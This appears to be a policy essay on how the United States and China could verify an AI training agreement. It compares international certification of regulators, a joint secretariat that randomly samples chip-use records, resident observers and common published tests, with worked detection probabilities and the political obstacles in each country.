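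Independence matters more for whistleblower programmes. They are among the methods closest to being ready, but an engineer who told a rival about a secret training run could go to prison for espionage. Baker and colleagues propose narrow programmes that keep reports out of public view, and they consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. For this to work inside a country, the engineer needs a lawful place to report. That place can hardly be an office controlled by the ministry that ordered the run, because she needs good reason to think that nobody there will give the ministry her name.

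Outside methods also reveal little about accidents. A sensor may show that a group of chips was busy on the night an AI agent attacked a foreign hospital, but not whether anyone intended the attack. To find that out, the other government needs the developer's account and an investigator who can test it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord does not require them to inform regulators either. China's government has more power over its companies, but many of the people with the most technical knowledge work in institutes that cannot demand access to the best models.

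The main US testing centre is also short of money. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

Finally, a device can raise an alarm but cannot investigate it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls for investigations whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and for enforcement if investigators confirm it. If a sensor goes silent, the cause may be sabotage or a blown fuse. Domestic engineers could be at the site within an hour, while a foreign team might need visas. By the time the foreign team arrived, the only evidence of what had happened might be the domestic engineers' notes.

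## Arrangements that combine domestic regulators with outside checks

If foreign inspectors must rely on a domestic engineer's notes, the two states need rules about who keeps those notes and who can ask to see more. Agreements could differ widely in how much of the work they leave to the domestic regulator. A rival will mainly want to know who holds the data, who can block a finding and what happens after an adverse report.

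### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or AI projects. It would check whether a state had written agreed standards into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The paper's sample standards include licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The domestic regulator would issue the licences and deal with the companies.

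The proposal is modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits each state's system for overseeing air safety and publishes the results. ICAO has no power to punish a state that fails an audit, but failing can still be expensive because other states can restrict access on the basis of ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of those standards. Under Chinese law, foreign flight-crew licences are accepted only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

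A state could pass the right laws and never enforce them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that outside organisations sometimes check enforcement as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rates states on 11 outcomes and puts those with weak measures on a public "grey" or "black" list.

Under the certification proposal, companies' data would stay with the domestic regulator. Trager and colleagues think that an international body with close access to the leading developers would probably spread their techniques to other countries. That risk is a good reason to keep domestic regulators in the system, but keeping the data with them also lets a government block a finding by withholding the relevant files from the certifiers.

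The organisation's board could block a finding too. The most powerful states largely agree on air safety and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI regulation differ more. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. The United States and China would then help decide on each other's certificates, and perhaps on their own.

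If a state lost its certificate, certified states would refuse to import goods made with its AI and could stop selling it chips. They might also have to write these bans into their own law to stay certified, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. The arrangement could unravel if a major market left. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could start it and use trade to draw in the rest.

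A certificate is mostly evidence of a regulator's competence. It would probably not have exposed the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, because the FAA was a capable regulator that Boeing had misled. It also cannot show how a regulator would behave if its government decided to cheat. The proposal by Trager and colleagues excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. They chose civilian AI because they expected serious risks to appear there first and thought military limits would take longer to negotiate.

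States could also ask the organisation to inspect companies directly. Smaller countries might do this to save money, but it could also make a state more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might be less credible.

### A joint secretariat

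A body that belonged to both rivals could check a domestic regulator's individual findings. Daley describes a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern together. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Such a secretariat could also recheck a random sample of the regulator's findings instead of repeating all its work. Daley does not propose this, but nuclear inspectors already use random sampling to test states' accounts.

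Developers and data centres would keep their full records, and the secretariat would receive only the figures listed in the agreement. The secretariat could ask for more when it rechecked a finding. Developers' secrets would still be at some risk, because half the secretariat's staff might come from the rival state.

Joint control could easily lead to deadlock. If the board had equal numbers of members from each state and needed a majority to act, either state could block an adverse finding about itself. The states could avoid some of this deadlock by having the staff report every mismatch to both governments at once, without a vote. The board would then decide only whether the mismatch amounted to a breach. Daley wants the states to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

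Staffing a secretariat to recheck records would be difficult. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat that rechecked a fifth of the records would need fewer of these engineers than one that rechecked every record.

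### Observers inside the regulator

Rivals have more often sent their own inspectors. In the 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

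Those inspectors watched factories. The idea of placing observers inside a regulator extrapolates from that practice and from the IAEA's practice of observing Euratom's inspectors. The American and Chinese regulators might each host an official from the other country, who would see the inspection schedule, join some visits and compare the inspectors' drafts with the published report.

The regulator would keep the data, and the observer could read files but not copy them. She could not stop or change a report, but if a minister's office had removed a paragraph, she could tell her own government the same day, and no joint board could prevent her. Her government would then have to decide what to do about a claim it might be unable to prove to anyone else.

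The host could still hide a lot. Every missile had to leave Votkinsk through a gate, but a regulator's decision not to inspect a building may never appear in a file. The regulator's inspectors might also write less down with a foreign official in the office. Both governments would assume, probably correctly, that some observers were spies, which matters because a regulator's files contain secrets from every leading developer in the country.

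### Common tests with published results

Two states could each keep their own inspectors and agree only on how to test. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending international accreditation networks, which help countries recognise one another's certificates, to AI. Dong proposes that outside parties run tests that others can repeat, and that developers not be the only ones holding the records.

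Some of the groundwork exists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires developers to test for extreme risks before release, and that Chinese standards are moving in the same direction. Some tests will probably remain classified, according to the article, while scientists standardise others for open use. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices, which could be a first step towards the open tests.

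Each state would hold its own data and publish its results. Its government could block a finding by not publishing it, and an adverse result would have no automatic consequences. But a rival state could repeat the test, without asking permission, on any model it could download or buy access to. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, bars its members from testing a certified product again. An AI agreement would have to omit that rule, because a rival gains confidence mainly by repeating the tests.

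Common tests can show what a released model is capable of, but not whether someone has secretly trained a larger one. They are more useful for detecting secret training if the two states test monitoring equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that research on verification may be particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. AI researchers would have to work much faster than this group, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before the methods became part of a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

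### A US-China agreement, step by step

Daley gives the example of an agreement that prohibits any training run above a set size unless the state declares it in advance and allows monitoring. Declared runs can be any size. Its purpose is to warn each state of what the other is doing, so it suits rivals who both expect to keep developing AI and fear being surprised. A state that thought a short lead would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

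The table divides the work, with random sampling added to Daley's outline.

| Step | Domestic task | Outside task |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer reports a planned run, and the regulator checks the plan and passes it on | The secretariat compares the plan with the chips known to be at the site |
| Record-keeping | National law makes data centres keep records that reveal tampering | The secretariat receives the agreed figures |
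| Sampling | The regulator supplies full records for the chosen sites | The secretariat picks the sites at random and rechecks their records |
| Anomaly | The regulator secures the logs and questions the operator | The secretariat tests the explanation against other evidence |
| Requested access | The regulator makes the company open the site and covers unrelated work | The secretariat's inspectors choose what to examine |
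| Finding | The regulator stops an illegal run and penalises the company | The secretariat reports to both governments, which apply the agreed consequences |

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state has declared 100 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s. Every month each site sends in a record of its chip use, which the domestic regulator has checked. A secret run of that size would take five sites about four months, so five of the 100 records would be false each month.

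The secretariat rechecks 20 records at random. It misses the fraud only if all five false records are among the 80 that it leaves alone. The chance of this is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so it catches at least one false record about 68% of the time, assuming that it always recognises one. A clean sample is then about 3.1 times as likely if the state complies. It would raise a rival's confidence in compliance from 80% to 93%, whether or not the regulator is independent.

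If the secretariat draws a fresh sample every month, its chance of catching the run reaches 90% by the second month and 99% by the fourth. Using only one site would not help the state much. The secretariat would have a 20% chance of picking that site in any month, but the run would take about 19 months, so the overall chance of catching it would again be about 99%.

A very large site poses a greater risk. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 29 days and submit a single false record, which a random sample of 20 would miss four times out of five. The secretariat should therefore check the largest sites every month and sample the others.

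A mismatch does not prove that the state has cheated. Suppose that 1% of honest records contain a mistake. A sample of 20 would then contain at least one mismatch 18% of the time in a state that complied, and 74% of the time in the state with five false records. A rival that had been 80% sure of compliance should be about 50% sure after seeing a mismatch, so it needs more evidence before it accuses the state of cheating.

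Suppose one site's record lists its chips as idle for 300 hours, but its electricity meter readings suggest they were busy. The unrecorded work could total about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2% of a run at the threshold. The domestic regulator can reach the site that day and copy the logs before anyone overwrites them. If the operator blames a faulty meter, the secretariat can compare the readings with the power company's bills. It can also recheck the other 80 records for the same discrepancy.

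If the explanation fails, the secretariat asks for managed access, in which inspectors see what they need while the host conceals unrelated secrets. The regulator can legally compel the company to admit them. The inspectors should choose which equipment to examine and which staff to interview, because a government with something to hide would otherwise choose for them. The agreement also needs a deadline after which a refusal counts against the state.

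If the company acted alone, the domestic regulator is best placed to respond because it can stop the run at once. The secretariat then only needs to confirm that the chips have stopped. If the government ordered the run, the regulator may not be able to stop it, and the rival state has to rely on the secretariat's finding and the penalties agreed in advance.

If the record arrives at the end of the month and the recheck, explanation and visit take another month, a four-month run will be half finished when inspectors reach the site. The 29-day run would already be over. Daley says that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and therefore wants the hardware to report during training.

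### Sites that nobody declared

Sampling can test only the records on the list. If the state builds a 101st data centre and never declares it, the secretariat cannot select it for checking, even if it rechecks all 100 declared centres.

Suppose the rival thinks that a cheating state is as likely to use a hidden site as to falsify five records. A clean sample of 20 then raises its confidence in compliance from 80% to 86%, not 93%. If the rival is certain that any cheating would happen at a hidden site, the sample should leave its confidence at 80%.

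The secretariat therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the list. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what the declared sites need. Suppose factory and customs records account for 540,000 chips, but the declared sites hold 500,000. The missing 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. They might instead be broken or in storage, which a good domestic register could show.

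The chips could also be abroad. Daley simplifies the example to two states and acknowledges that a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. The threshold would also need revision, because as training becomes more efficient, runs below it can produce more capable models.

### A Party-led regulator and one the president can dismiss

A certifier that required regulators to be independent of their governments would have to fail both the Chinese and American ones, because the Communist Party leads China's main regulator and a president could probably dismiss the head of any new American one at will. The certifier would more likely drop the requirement and judge each regulator by its record of enforcing rules against companies. A rival state would then learn very little from the certificate about a training run that the government had ordered.

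Trade penalties would also be hard to use between the United States and China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold, and a ban on all goods made with Chinese or American AI would be very disruptive. American membership looks unlikely at present in any case. According to VOA, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

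Foreign observers would detect political interference more easily when it came through American dismissals than through Chinese Party control. A Chinese observer in Washington would see the head of the regulator leave and could check whether the inspectors' drafts became milder afterwards. An American observer in Beijing might see nothing unusual, because the important instructions would come from Party meetings she could not attend. Washington could reasonably complain that it was revealing more about its own regulator than it was learning about China's.

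Publication of test results has already proved easy to interrupt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* says the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026, four days after he started, over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented an executive order. A Chinese analyst waiting for the next American result could not have known whether the delay was administrative or due to a bad result.

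China has a different problem because no ministry is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand the models often lack the power to make decisions. Experts who agree on a method for common tests may therefore be unable to promise that their governments will use it or publish the results. Asia Society expects a mix of technical exchanges and political oversight, rather than a single treaty, to develop over at least one to two years.

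A joint secretariat that takes its own samples depends least on either regulator's independence. If it picks the records itself and can recheck them against the hardware, a false record is just as easy to detect whether it came from a Party official or an intimidated American commissioner. The secretariat still needs both regulators to cooperate, and either government could order its own regulator to stop.

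The agreement could make some responses automatic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have tended not to demand special inspections of a suspected violator with a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection without any state having to accuse another. The United States and China would accuse each other more readily than those states did, but either might keep quiet before a summit or a trade deal.

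The same idea could protect the regulators. If a president dismissed the head of the American regulator while the secretariat was investigating an anomaly, the secretariat could gain an immediate right to visit the site. The dismissal would still be lawful, but it would no longer be a good way to stop the investigation. A rule triggered by dismissals would rarely work in China, where pressure on the regulator would be harder to see. The trigger there would have to be a visible event, such as a late record or a refused visit.

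Military data centres would need separate terms in both countries if the regulators could not supply the secretariat with records from them.
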